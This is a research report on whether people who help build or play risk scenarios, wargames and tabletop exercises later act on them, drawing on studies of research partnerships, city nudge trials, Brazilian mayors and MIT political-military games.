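# Does Helping to Build Risk Scenarios Change What Decision Makers Later Do?

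## What taking part means and what would count as a change

A risk scenario is a detailed account of how a danger, such as a flood, a cyberattack or the opening weeks of a war, could unfold. People use it to think through decisions before they have to make them, not to predict what will happen. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) dates scenarios as a formal tool to the late 1950s, when researchers at RAND, an American research institute, began describing possible conditions in which a weapons system or military strategy would have to work. Emergency managers, armed forces, companies and environmental agencies now use scenarios.

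*Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning* (Andersen, Hansen and Selin, 2021), a review of 30 European projects, found that the scenario writers of the 1960s showed no particular concern in their books with involving outsiders. Since then, people in the field have come to accept the value of involvement almost without question. According to Andersen and her colleagues, the usual argument is that people who help to create a scenario get a sense of what it would be like to live in the world it describes, absorb its lessons and are more likely to act on them.

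That is plausible, but organisers tend to state it with more confidence than the evidence allows. RAND researchers reviewed 52 studies for the European Environment Agency and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims that people often make for scenarios. Several of the studies showed individuals learning something, but only one quantified whether organisations performed better. The review is old and much research has followed, but most of the debate is still about the gap between what a participant learns and what an organisation does.

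### Three kinds of exercise

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people say, step by step, how they would respond to an unfolding scenario. For example, one region's emergency managers, health officials and police commanders might talk through an event around a table, without moving vehicles or calling hospitals. Each has a situation manual, the background booklet prescribed in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A facilitator describes an event at a simulated time and then gives the group a list of problems to discuss. In a basic tabletop the scenario stays the same. In a more advanced one, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, players receive prewritten messages, such as a simulated telephone call, that change the situation. The group ends by recommending changes to its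 plans, and the organisers write an after-action report on what happened and what needs fixing. Senior people also take part in these exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which fifteen to twenty officials played a cabinet facing AI-enabled cyberattacks.

In a wargame the players make decisions against opponents or a control team, and those decisions change what happens next. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) centres its definition on this two-way influence, and NATO asks for players making decisions, friction from the mechanics of the game, and feedback. Live opponents are not required. In 1990 Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on the subject, defined a wargame by the decisions of players on "opposing sides", but the Naval Postgraduate School notes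 that by 2007 his definition included only the players' decisions and not the opposing sides.

A good example is the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which ran war games between 1942 and 1945. Players acted as commanders of convoy escorts and watched the game only through a restrictive screen, so that they saw about as much as a captain would see in battle. The staff hid the tracks of the U-boats. Officers practiced for a fight they were about to join, and the staff learned that the submarines were attacking from inside the convoy, using the supply ships as cover.

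Organisers use the word "game" loosely, but in a game the players' decisions affect what happens next. If a group decides to close a port and the script continues as it would have anyway, the event is a tabletop exercise.

In a scenario-building workshop, the participants create the scenarios themselves. *Participatory scenario planning* (Hamann, Hichert and Sitas, 2022) describes the usual course. The organisers pick a mixed group of people with a stake in some place or problem, and often begin with the history of that place or problem. The group then chooses two highly uncertain forces, such as the strength of the economy and of governance, and crosses them in a two-by-two grid. Each of the four cells becomes a story, which the participants can fill out with invented headlines and statistics. They then work back to the present, asking what would have to happen and who would have to do it.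 The workshop produces a set of stories and sometimes a list of actions.

Participatory foresight means building scenarios together with the people who will have to make decisions or live with the results. *Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research* (Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues, 2015) compared 23 such projects, most of them about land, water or conservation. The work is slow. The median project took a year and held three workshops, with an average of about 26 people at each.

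### Readers, players and builders

This report distinguishes between readers, who receive the finished analysis, players, who act inside a scenario that other people wrote, and builders, who help to write the scenario or the analysis. Researchers use the term co-production when analysts and the intended users make an analysis together, from the question to the findings. Oliver, Roche and colleagues (2018) sort the research in a similar way in *Stakeholder Engagement for Development Impact Evaluation and Evidence Synthesis*, a paper for Britain's aid ministry. They separate people engaging with existing findings from people taking part in producing research.

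In most exercises that organisers call participatory, the participants play through a scenario they did not help to build. In emergency management this is deliberate. FEMA assigns the scenario to a planning team whose members typically do not play. They are "trusted agents", and where a small organisation has to let them play as well, FEMA warns them not to divulge sensitive details. This separation is sound, because an official who already knows that the power will fail at noon cannot show how she would react to the news. It also means that exercise staff build the scenario, and the leaders who would make the decisions in a real emergency first see it on the day. FEMA does want the planners to go back to those leaders for guidance at every planning meeting, but this gives the leaders influence over the aims of the exercise and very little over the story.

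Wargames also separate the jobs. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes the sponsor, who sets the problem, from the design team, the controllers and the players. But players still shape the story as they play. Perla and Ed McGrady, whom the ministry quotes, call games "story-living experiences", and the ministry wants the narrative to follow from the players' choices. In tabletop exercises, players propose the changes that go into the after-action report. A player can therefore help shape the findings without having helped build the scenario, and a study that groups all participants together will miss this.

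Participants in foresight projects write the scenarios less often than the word "participatory" suggests. Andersen and colleagues found stakeholders at every stage of their 30 projects, but with very unequal influence. Some only gave interviews at the start. Others ranked driving forces from a list, or commented on drafts that the project team then revised. In ARTEMIS, an Austrian project on renewable energy, stakeholders ranked 16 scenarios that researchers had already developed. In PRELUDE, a project on European land use, by contrast, stakeholders had full responsibility for the storylines, and the experts and the sponsoring agency only supported them. The project's write-up describes a strong feeling of ownership. Among the 23 projects that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues compared, participants developed the storylines in ten and the research team did so in eight.

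Andersen and colleagues also cite critics who found that when local participants write the scenarios themselves, they may know too little about outside forces and produce stories that conflict with the science.

### What could change afterwards

In an invented case, a hospital group holds a tabletop exercise on the loss of its computer network, and the chief executive takes part with a dozen managers. The possible effects, in order of their distance from the event, are as follows.

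| Outcome | In the hospital group | How an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The managers rate the day highly | A feedback form at the door |
| Recall | Months later they can describe the hour when nobody could find the paper records | A later interview or test |
| Changed belief | The chief executive thinks a week-long failure likelier than she did before | The same questions before and after |
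| Stated intention | She says she will pay for a backup system | A survey, or her words in the room |
| Decision | The board approves the money | Minutes and budgets |
| Lasting organisational change | Two years on, the backup works and new staff train on it | An inspection |
| Better conduct in a real crisis | The network fails and the staff cope better than they otherwise would have | Records of real incidents, set against similar hospitals |

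Uptake means a change in a decision, plan, budget or programme that draws on the analysis and that an outsider could verify. Follow-through means carrying out the actions that an exercise showed to be needed, such as getting a backup working after the board has voted for it.

An early outcome does not establish a later one, because something different can go wrong at each step. A manager can enjoy the day and learn nothing, remember the scenario but think it far-fetched, or believe it and have no budget to act. Oliver and colleagues draw on a finding from social psychology that behaviour changes when people have the capability, opportunity and motivation to change it. An exercise can motivate people in an afternoon, but it rarely gives them money or authority. Suppose, for illustration, that each outcome has a two-in-three chance of leading to the next. After the six steps that follow satisfaction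 with the exercise, only about 9 per cent of satisfied participants would act better in a crisis as a result.

Later outcomes do not always depend on earlier ones, either. A conscientious deputy can turn the after-action report into a new procedure even if everyone who attended has forgotten the exercise.

Organisers mostly measure an event's immediate effects. In DomPrep's *Creating a New Standard for Evaluating Tabletop Exercises*, John Duda and Scott Glick, who run a company that sells exercises, rightly criticise FEMA's sample feedback form for asking participants for general opinions. They add that no industry standard exists for judging the effect of tabletop exercises over time. Their own weighted questionnaire has much the same weakness. It gives triple weight to the statement that "I or my organization will be changing the way" they respond to incidents. Duda and Glick treat the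 answers as a help in measuring behaviour, but a participant who agrees has only stated an intention. Another item asks whether the organisation has improved its ability to respond, which participants cannot know while they are still in the conference room. Duda and Glick also cite a study of 26 paediatricians and public health practitioners whose emergency knowledge and confidence rose after a tabletop exercise. That result is useful, but it doesn't show how the participants would handle a disaster.

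Words like "use" make the order even less clear. By Oliver and colleagues' definition, a report can have many users but no uptake. They count people as users of evidence if they engage with research and act on it in some way, which may only mean considering it in a discussion before a decision.

Few researchers stay long enough to see later outcomes. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues found that only 11 of their 23 projects monitored their effects, and only three continued to do so after the project ended. They had strong evidence of long-term impact in two projects, one in Indonesia and one in Papua New Guinea. This could mean that the effects are rare or that researchers didn't look for them. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because five of the seven projects with strong evidence of any impact had carried out a formal evaluation. Their reading is reasonable, though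 they were judging projects they had run themselves.

Some practitioners would object to this ordering. Hamann and colleagues write that connecting scenario planning with concrete action is "notoriously challenging" and that the collaborative process is more often the key objective than the scenarios are. Collaboration may be enough for a community trying to get farmers and park managers to talk to each other, but it is not enough for an exercise meant to prepare officials for a crisis.

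### How taking part might work

Taking part could affect later action through belief, commitment, contacts and organisational follow-through. First, working through a sequence of events may make a danger seem more likely or more concrete, so that people choose differently. Second, people who have put their own work or public word into an analysis may stand by it when it becomes inconvenient. Third, people who have worked through an imagined crisis together know whom to call in a real one. Fourth, the exercise may produce a list of repairs, each with a person responsible and a deadline, which the organisation then carries out.

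These routes affect different people. If commitment is the main route, builders should act more than players, and players more than readers. Contacts should help players about as much as builders. A well-written report might shift beliefs without any exercise, and a list of repairs can reach people who never attended.

### Compared with whom?

Suppose the hospital group buys its backup system. The chief executive may have been planning to buy it for years, or a rival hospital may have lost its network that same month. To know what the exercise contributed, an investigator needs a comparison group of similar people or organisations that did not take part. A study that makes this comparison is called a counterfactual study.

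The choice of comparison group determines what the study can show. Comparing hospitals that took part with hospitals that did nothing can show only that an exercise is better than nothing, which few people doubt. The organisers believe that taking part beats reading, so the right comparison is with readers who received the same analysis. Testing whether building matters requires comparing people who built the scenario with people who only played it. Time spent also matters, because someone who spends three days on a subject and someone who spends forty minutes with a report differ in more than their role.

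An investigator also cannot simply compare people who attended with people who stayed away, because different kinds of people accept an invitation. In a forestry project in northern Sweden, only 14 of the 70 stakeholders invited to a workshop came. The same problem arises with companies. The European Environment Agency's reviewers found one study of organisational performance, which linked scenario use to higher profits and returns in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. They also noted that the businesses using scenarios are mostly large, capital-intensive firms that plan more than ten years ahead. Using scenarios may have made firms more profitable, or profitable firms may be better able to afford them.

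The Ministry of Defence points out that no two sessions of a wargame run alike, because players make different choices from the same starting position. Two groups of players may therefore have learned different things, so an investigator who wants to compare players fairly with readers has to write up one particular game for the readers.

Without a comparison, it is easy to credit an exercise with too much. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels, but in the game the crossing took 34 days and France fell before Britain could help. The Ministry of Defence believes that the game changed British strategy and the opening campaign of 1914. It could plausibly have led to better plans for mobilisation and the Channel crossing. But the ministry's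 list of results also includes the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had signed in April 1904, a year before the game. The ministry also attributes much of the game's influence to one of its architects, who made sure that Parliament discussed the results. Members of Parliament had not played and, like readers of a report, only received the findings, so if the case supports anything, it supports delivering findings well rather than taking part.

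## Are jointly produced analyses used more than delivered ones?

The evidence closest to this question comes from development economics, not crisis planning. Over the past two decades, economists have increasingly designed and run their studies with ministries, tax offices and regulators, hoping that an agency will act on findings it helped to produce. Bonargent (2024), in *Can Research with Policymakers Change the World?*, followed 511 research projects to see how often that happened. The projects began between 2009 and 2018 in 38 low- and middle-income countries. All had grants from the International Growth Centre, a research funder whose main donor is the British foreign ministry.

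### Five hundred research projects

The Growth Centre must report to its donor every year on what its grants have changed. For each project that seems to have had an influence, its staff collect officials' emails, minutes, draft policies and public statements. Bonargent turned these files into a dataset. She counted a project as a partnership if at least one policymaking body took an active part in designing it or carrying it out. Researchers applying for grants sometimes name an official they have met once as a government counterpart, so she accepted a claim of partnership only if the documents gave specifics. Of the projects, 34 per cent met this standard.

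Her definition of uptake was also strict. It covered agencies that started, expanded, redesigned or cut a programme, took over a tool such as a data system, or commissioned further work from the same researchers. She left out changes of mind, because an official can claim one without acting on it and because researchers who are close to a ministry are more likely to hear about it. The definition was less strict in one respect, since it counted an official document that stated an intention to adopt a programme, and governments do not carry out everything they intend.

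Of the projects without partners, 2.9 per cent led to uptake. The rate for partnerships was 17 to 20 percentage points higher, depending on how much Bonargent adjusted for the country, the budget and the researchers' seniority and university. In round numbers, 10 of the 340 projects without partners changed something that an outsider could check, compared with 40 of the 170 partnerships.

On the headline measure, partnerships are seven times as likely to lead to uptake, but this ratio depends heavily on what is counted. When Bonargent counted everything in the Growth Centre's files, including changed beliefs and contributions to debate, 30 per cent of projects without officials as partners had some influence, and the rate for partnerships was 20 to 30 points higher. That gap in points is at least as large as on the headline measure, but it makes partnerships at most twice as likely to have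 influence.

Partnership also made little difference when a project produced nothing to act on. Among the 255 projects old enough for their academic results to be in, the gap in uptake between projects with and without partnership was about 31 points for those that led to a published article. For those that did not, it was about 6 points, which chance could easily explain. Bonargent suggests that many unpublished projects were exploratory or found no effect. Officials who help with an inconclusive study mostly seem to leave things as they are, which suggests that involvement does not make them want to act regardless of the findings.

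This dataset counts an agency as a partner whether it only opened its records to the researchers or posed the question and helped to plan the study, so a partner did not necessarily help to build the analysis. Each partner is also an organisation, so the official who attended the planning meetings may not have been the one who later made the decision.

### How selection could produce the gap

Bonargent calls her estimate an upper bound on the effect of partnership, not a measurement of it, because the researchers and officials who form partnerships are unusual people. A selection effect is a gap between two groups that exists because different kinds of people joined them, not because of what happened to them there.

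Some researchers are better at getting on with officials, which helps them both to form a partnership and to persuade the partner afterwards. Bonargent could adjust for rank, seniority and whether a researcher had studied in the country, but not for this ability. A skilled researcher may also save partnerships for the projects that a government is most likely to act on, so comparing each researcher's partnered and unpartnered projects would not isolate the effect of partnership either.

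Officials also choose which collaborations to join. In the most obvious case, a ministry invites economists to evaluate a programme that it has already designed and means to expand anyway. Bonargent looked for this and found only three projects in which the partner had designed the programme beforehand or was already running it. Her results hardly changed when she left them out. But leaving them out does not remove cases in which an official wanted change without yet having a programme. For example, a tax commissioner who is fed up with paper records and open to almost any replacement is likely to accept researchers' offer of help and to keep whatever they build together.

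A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 40 per cent of partnerships involve an official like the tax commissioner, and that such officials act on 45 per cent of the findings that reach them, whoever produced the findings. Suppose that the other 60 per cent of partnerships do no better than ordinary projects and lead to uptake 3 per cent of the time. The overall rate is then

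0.40 × 45 + 0.60 × 3 = 18 + 1.8 = 19.8 per cent.

Partnerships would beat other projects by 17 points, the bottom of Bonargent's range, although partnership had done nothing at all. All it did was gather the willing officials in one group. Other assumptions lead to the same total:

| Partnerships with an official already inclined to change | Uptake in those partnerships | Uptake in the other partnerships | Overall uptake | What partnership added for the other officials |
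|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 3% | 19.8% | Nothing |
| 20% | 45% | 14% | 20.2% | 11 points |
| None | n/a | 20% | 20% | 17 points |

The overall rate is not enough to tell these cases apart. An investigator would also have to know what the officials wanted before the researchers arrived.

Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole difference, though. If willing officials acted on a quarter of the findings instead of 45 per cent, more than three-quarters of all partnerships would need to have had a willing official, which seems a lot. The projects without partners were not neglected either, since the Growth Centre's country offices helped all researchers to meet officials and present their results. Partnership probably has some effect, but Bonargent's figures are compatible with one much smaller than 17 points.

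The usual remedy would be to assign partnerships by lot. Bonargent thinks that this is close to impossible. A partnership depends on two sides getting on, most of those formed by lottery would fail, and a trial would need a huge sample to detect anything. Forbidding half of a group of willing researchers to work with governments would be informative but indefensible. (A one-day exercise would be far easier to assign by lot than a two-year partnership.)

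She also raises the harder problem of what to compare a partnership with. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists worked with the pollution regulator on a new system for auditing factories. The new audits were more accurate, emissions fell, and the regulator rewrote its rules. Only the regulator can change the audit system, so nobody could have run the same project without it.

In Kenya, researchers found that hiring teachers on contracts renewable for good performance helped pupils learn. Another team later repeated the scheme with charities and again with the Ministry of Education, and the ministry's version failed. Bonargent attributes the failure to a contract that a government could not enforce, legally or politically. If ministry officials had helped design the scheme from the start, they might have noticed this problem and produced a different contract.

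The Kenyan case matters to organisers of scenario workshops because joint work can help in two ways. It may make officials more willing to act, or it may produce an analysis that a government can use. If the benefit comes mainly from a better analysis, a few well-chosen officials on the design team could provide it, and colleagues who only read the result would benefit too. Bonargent's comparison does not separate these two effects.

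### Partnerships before an election

Bonargent also compared the date of each proposal with the nearest election in the country concerned. Among researchers who applied for money after an election, 39 per cent had a policymaking partner. The rate was about 10 percentage points lower among those who applied in the two years before one. Officials near an election have less time, and they do not know who will be in charge afterwards. Researchers plan around elections, and one proposal asked for money urgently because its authors saw only a "narrow window" for reform before a vote about 15 months away.

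The partnerships that did form before an election seem to have led to less uptake. Bonargent estimates that uptake fell by about 15 points, but this estimate is uncertain. Her tables separate a small decline across all projects from an extra decline of about 10 points for partnerships, which has a standard error of 7 and could be due to chance.

If the decline is real, the most likely cause is inattention. Bonargent's estimates stayed about the same when she looked only at elections that kept the same party in power, so the decline probably isn't due to new governments dropping their predecessors' projects. She thinks officials facing a vote have little time for partnerships, or sign up because a famous university looks good. Researchers from the top economics departments had productive partnerships throughout the electoral cycle, apparently because they could afford local staff to do the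 work that officials had no time for. An official can be a formal partner and contribute almost nothing, so an organiser can learn little from an attendance list about how much anyone took part.

### Cities that tested their own letters

The officials in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) come much closer to being builders. The paper traces 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. The trials tested nudges, which are small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do. In one trial, a city randomly sent drivers with overdue traffic fines either its usual letter or a simpler one, then counted who paid within three months.

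City staff wrote the new versions with the behavioural scientists. The lawyers and communications teams raised objections before the trial began, and everyone tried to test only changes that the city could keep if they worked. The changes cost little, and the evidence came from the city's own residents. On average, the nudges raised the rate of the desired behaviour by 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 15 per cent. If helping to make an analysis leads people to act on it, it should have done so here.

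From March 2021 the researchers spent a year emailing and phoning the departments to ask what they were now sending out. The cities had adopted a tested version in 20 of the 73 cases (27 per cent). This count misses some indirect influence. For example, one department counts as not having adopted the change because it dropped the text reminders it had tested for court hearings, even though it began sending similar texts about citations.

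The 27 per cent cannot show whether cities use co-designed findings more than delivered ones, because nobody gave the same findings to cities that had not helped to produce them. The rate may well be higher than a posted report would have achieved, but it is still low for a setting where many of the usual excuses for not using findings were missing. DellaVigna and colleagues point to similar rates elsewhere. Of 41 innovations that the American aid agency USAID funded and tested, 24 per cent went on to reach more than a million people.

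The strength of the results barely affected which nudges the cities adopted. They adopted 30 per cent of those that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25 per cent of those that had done worse than the usual practice. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent in the bottom third of trials to 38 per cent in the top third, but with only 73 trials this could be chance. Cities may have kept nudges that appeared to backfire because staff were attached to wording they had helped to write, or because nobody got round to changing it back.

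The best predictor by far of whether a city adopted a tested message was whether it had already been sending a version of it before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of the 21 cases (67 per cent) where the trial altered an existing letter or email, and adopted the message in 6 of the 52 cases (12 per cent) where the trial created a new one. The 118 people asked to predict the results, mostly academics and members of nudge units, expected a difference of 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55.

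DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia, the tendency of organisations to keep doing what their routines already provide for. A city that sends a letter every month already has a person, a budget line and a date for it, and can change the wording in an afternoon. A new letter requires someone to decide to send it at all. In the failed cases with new messages, cities had stopped sending anything rather than gone back to an older version.

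Other explanations fit less well. Printing and postage cannot be the main obstacle, because the gap was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run cannot explain it either, because the gap also appears between trials within the same city. The researchers cannot rule out that officials believed more strongly in the changes to existing letters from the start, but the gap was just as large after they adjusted for the trial features they could observe.

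Forgetting does not seem to explain why cities did not adopt some nudges that worked. Several city staff brought up the results years later, and 14 of 15 remembered them correctly. When asked what would have helped, staff from trials that had worked but led to no change ranked priority from decision makers near the top and stronger evidence and reminders at the bottom. If the cities had adopted every effective nudge, the outcomes they cared about would have improved by an average of 2.7 points, instead of about 0.9.

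By the same logic, the hospital group that rehearsed losing its network would find it easier to add a line to a checklist nurses already fill in than to set up a backup system that no department is responsible for. Having the chief executive in the room may help most when the remedy is new, because she can make someone responsible for it.

### Mayors who only heard the findings

People who had no part in an analysis sometimes act on it too. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, showed a sample letter and went through the results of several trials. The mayors could ask questions for 15 minutes and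 left with a short printed brief. The other 937 received no invitation.

Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of them. Of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent were sending some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised the rate by about 10 percentage points.

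The researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, because only 38 per cent of those invited came and keen mayors are more likely to attend. They then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of attending, assuming that an invitation does nothing for a mayor who stays away. The estimated effect of 10 points on those who attended therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 4 points between the invited and uninvited groups. The 10-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly nothing to 20 points.

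The mayors' task was also easy. Reminder letters are cheap, uncontroversial and already familiar in Brazil, and a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. But they found that beliefs about the letters were about 20 per cent more accurate in municipalities whose mayors had attended, even among tax officials who had not, so someone had passed the information on.

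In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, the team offered the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Officials were willing to give up an average of about 36 dollars' worth of an experimental budget to see a result. After seeing one, they moved their own estimates about a third of the way towards it, though roughly a quarter did not change theirs.

DellaVigna and colleagues also found evidence of inertia when they reanalysed the Brazilian data. They estimated that the session had a larger effect in municipalities that were already sending some communication, though they note that another model could explain the same pattern.

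Comparing the mayors' 10 points with Bonargent's 17 to 20 doesn't show that partnership is twice as effective as a talk. The Brazilian researchers picked a policy they knew to be effective and easy to copy, and most development research doesn't produce one. The mayors' result does show that the fair comparison for a workshop is a good briefing to the person in charge, not an unread report.

### What the controlled trials compared

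Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making*, reviewed 164 studies of attempts to get policymakers to use research. Only 18 were counterfactual studies, and some of these compared one form of help with another. Seven of the 18 measured whether anyone used the evidence, and most relied on officials' own accounts. None tested co-production, and none tested contact between policymakers and researchers by itself, although a few combined it with other kinds of help.

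The seven are listed here, and the Canadian trial appears twice because it tested two kinds of help. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely results vary between participants, not in percentage points. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

| Participants | What they received | Effect on use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 807 researchers, officials and practitioners in several countries | A policy brief, with or without an expert's opinion | No clear pattern |
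| 233 people working on health in French-speaking Africa | The same brief under different authors' names | Varied with the supposed author |
| 108 Canadian public health departments | Tailored messages summarising research | 0.66 (0.14 to 1.17) |
| The same departments | Messages and a knowledge broker | −0.08 (−0.59 to 0.43) |
| 190 junior ministers in Pakistan | Training in quantitative methods | 0.52 (0.23 to 0.80) |
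| Health officials in 12 US states | Several days of training, with later support | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| 1,818 Brazilian municipalities | A 45-minute session and a brief | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.20) |
| 96 US congressional offices | Quick access to trained researchers | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.65) |

The Canadian trial comes closest to comparing work with officials against simply sending them material. Nduku and colleagues describe this 2009 study, in which Dobbins and colleagues divided 108 departments into three equal groups. One group received tailored messages and access to an online store of research reviews. Another received the same plus a full-time knowledge broker, a specialist who found relevant research, explained how it applied locally and helped staff build their skills. The third received evidence without tailored messages or a broker.

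The messages increased the number of well-supported programmes that departments ran. Adding the broker wiped out this gain on average, though the broker seems to have helped departments that placed little value on research and held back those that already valued it. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that brokers spent their time on building skills, which may have slowed decisions down. Each group had 36 departments, and the departments rated their own research culture, so this difference needs to be tested in a second trial before anyone relies on it. It is at least a warning that more contact is not always better, since a department that knows how to use a summary may want only the summary.

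The American trial tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which trained researchers in how Congress works and put them in touch with congressional offices that dealt with child and family policy. Half of 96 offices took part. Crowley and colleagues (2021) counted the bills each office introduced and checked whether their wording referred to research, which is better than asking staff whether they had used any. Offices in the programme introduced more bills that referred to research and fewer that did not. The interval around each of these effects includes zero, so Nduku and colleagues are generous in calling the results particularly promising. A bill can also cite research that had no influence on what its sponsor wanted. And because the programme combined training, contact and access to evidence, nobody can say how much the contact contributed.

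Contact alone may have little effect. In a later American trial of 4,050 state legislators, also covered by the review, Scott and colleagues (2023) connected legislators and their staff with researchers by email during the COVID-19 pandemic. The effect on how often the legislators used research language in social media posts about the pandemic was close to zero. However, exchanging emails is very different from working on a joint project.

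The training in Pakistan worked better, and it suggests another reason partnerships might lead to uptake. Junior ministers who had studied quantitative methods were more likely to write letters recommending a deworming policy backed by a randomised trial, but no more likely to recommend school or orphanage repairs, for which they had seen no such evidence. An official who helps to run a study may pick up some of the same skills. If so, part of the benefit of joint work would carry over to studies the official did not help to run.

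Nduku and colleagues stopped searching for studies in January 2023. *Evaluation Academy 2025* (Evaluation Task Force, 2025) describes a randomised trial the British government has run since then, in which one group of civil servants took a course in evaluation while another waited for it. This trial also tested teaching rather than making an analysis together.

A newer experiment is relevant to inertia. In *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), 1,713 American local officials compared pairs of invented programmes with randomly varied details and chose which, if any, they would recommend. Officials were 28 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Local political support added about 9 points, and a good fit with existing processes added about 5.

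The order was reversed in the cities that ran their own trials, where the size of the effect mattered little and an existing letter made a difference of 55 points. The two studies differ in many ways, and fewer than 1 per cent of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part. But the results may differ partly because officials answering a survey do not have to find anyone to send the letter.

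## How taking part changes what people remember and believe

Officials who remember an analysis and believe it do not always act on it. Staff in the American cities that tested their own letters could usually recall the results, but many cities still did not send the messages that worked. However, officials are unlikely to push for a change if they have forgotten the analysis behind it or never believed it, and organisers of exercises think that players are more likely than readers to remember and believe an analysis.

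### Why acting might work better than reading

In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses in Virginia, argue that a wargame contains two stories, one that the designers write and one that the players make through what they decide, say and do. Unlike someone reading a novel about a naval battle, a player who has lost a ship has to explain the loss to his team and decide what to do next. Perla and McGrady call what he gains "synthetic experience" and expect him to carry it into real crises, including ones that look nothing like the game.

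If they are right, players should remember a scenario better than readers do. Players should also take unlikely disasters more seriously, because people easily dismiss such events until they have felt the consequences. And since players have to defend their choices to colleagues, they should notice some of the assumptions they had been making.

The theory behind this is weaker than the conclusion. Perla and McGrady borrow from neuroscience the idea that people believe everything in a story for an instant, then sort fact from fiction with a slower mental process. On their description, people do more of this sorting when they may have to act on the information. Perla and McGrady infer that players, who do have to act, disbelieve less than readers, but one could just as easily predict that players would be more sceptical.

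Perla and McGrady's main experimental evidence is a study of students who read one of two passages about how George Washington became president. Those who read the more suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, as if they had briefly doubted it. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much".

Perla and McGrady also describe how President Clinton read Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, and was so alarmed that he asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. In March 1998 the White House ran a wargame on the same subject. In April Clinton called a special cabinet meeting, and he then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. Perla and McGrady credit the novel and the game together, but they emphasize that the novel affected Clinton more than everything he had learned from official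 sources. Since he had only read the novel, the case is at least as good an argument for using fiction as for running a wargame.

### What players at MIT remembered

Between 1958 and 1964 the Center for International Studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran nine games in which diplomats, military officers and academics played governments in an imagined crisis, such as a civil war in Iran. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) reports how 82 of the 148 senior participants later answered questions about the experience.

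Interviewers met 25 of the players in person, some as long as six years after their game. Ten remembered it well, nine fairly well and six poorly. Ten of the 25 had thought further about the policy problems in the game. Among the 34 respondents who worked on policy, 19 could cite a case in which the game had been of practical use to them.

These are respectable figures for an event several years in the past, but they probably overstate how memorable the games were. Barringer and Whaley chose some of the interviewees for their known interest in gaming, and 11 of the 25 had played more than once, compared with 26 of all 148 participants. The test of recall was also easy, because a player passed if he could remember the purpose of the game and the crisis, even if he had forgotten how it ended. The survey also came from the centre that had run the games. Lincoln Bloomfield, the professor who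 had led them, acknowledged the risk of bias and said that he had employed investigators who were mainly interested in communications and survey research.

The larger problem is that Barringer and Whaley questioned only players. The centre had written a final report on each of the first eight games. If it had sent those reports to similar officials and questioned them years later, it could have compared players with readers directly. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether 76 per cent is more than a good report would have achieved.

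Barringer and Whaley also doubted that players learned much that was new. They called the main effect "sensitizing", meaning that players became more aware of things they already knew. One sign of this is that most professional groups rated the games highest for their own line of work. State Department officials thought them best for policy planning, academics for teaching and Defense Department staff for training. This effect is much weaker than the transformation that Perla and McGrady describe.

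The evidence on whether games expose hidden assumptions is mixed. One MIT player said, plausibly, that the pressure to settle disagreements within a team forced people to spell out the assumptions behind their preferences. But a fifth of those asked complained about the assumptions in the scenarios, and Barringer and Whaley noticed that players who had to imagine a world several years ahead tended to rely on their own picture of the present. Perla and McGrady describe a related failure, the "sanitary fantasy", in which designers leave out events that reflect badly on their own side. The two doubt that anyone designing a game about the Iraq war would have thought to include American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Games seem good at exposing assumptions that players disagree about, but poor at exposing those that everyone in their organization shares.

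### Players and non-players in the classroom

Adam Wunische made the comparison that the MIT survey lacked, though with students. In his experiment, cited in *Wargaming Preferences* (Rosen and Kerr 2024), students learned something at first from both a lecture and a simulation, but only those in the simulation retained it. This is the most direct support here for the claim about memory.

Rosen and Kerr's own study took place at the US Naval War College, where about half of 17 seminars added a wargame to their lessons on the Battle of Leyte Gulf and the Falklands War. In an earlier analysis, they found that officers who played did better on test questions about Leyte Gulf than those who did not. But instructors chose whether to use the game, and those who did may have been more enthusiastic teachers. The game also took six hours on top of the usual case study, and that much extra time on Leyte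 Gulf would probably have raised scores however the officers spent it.

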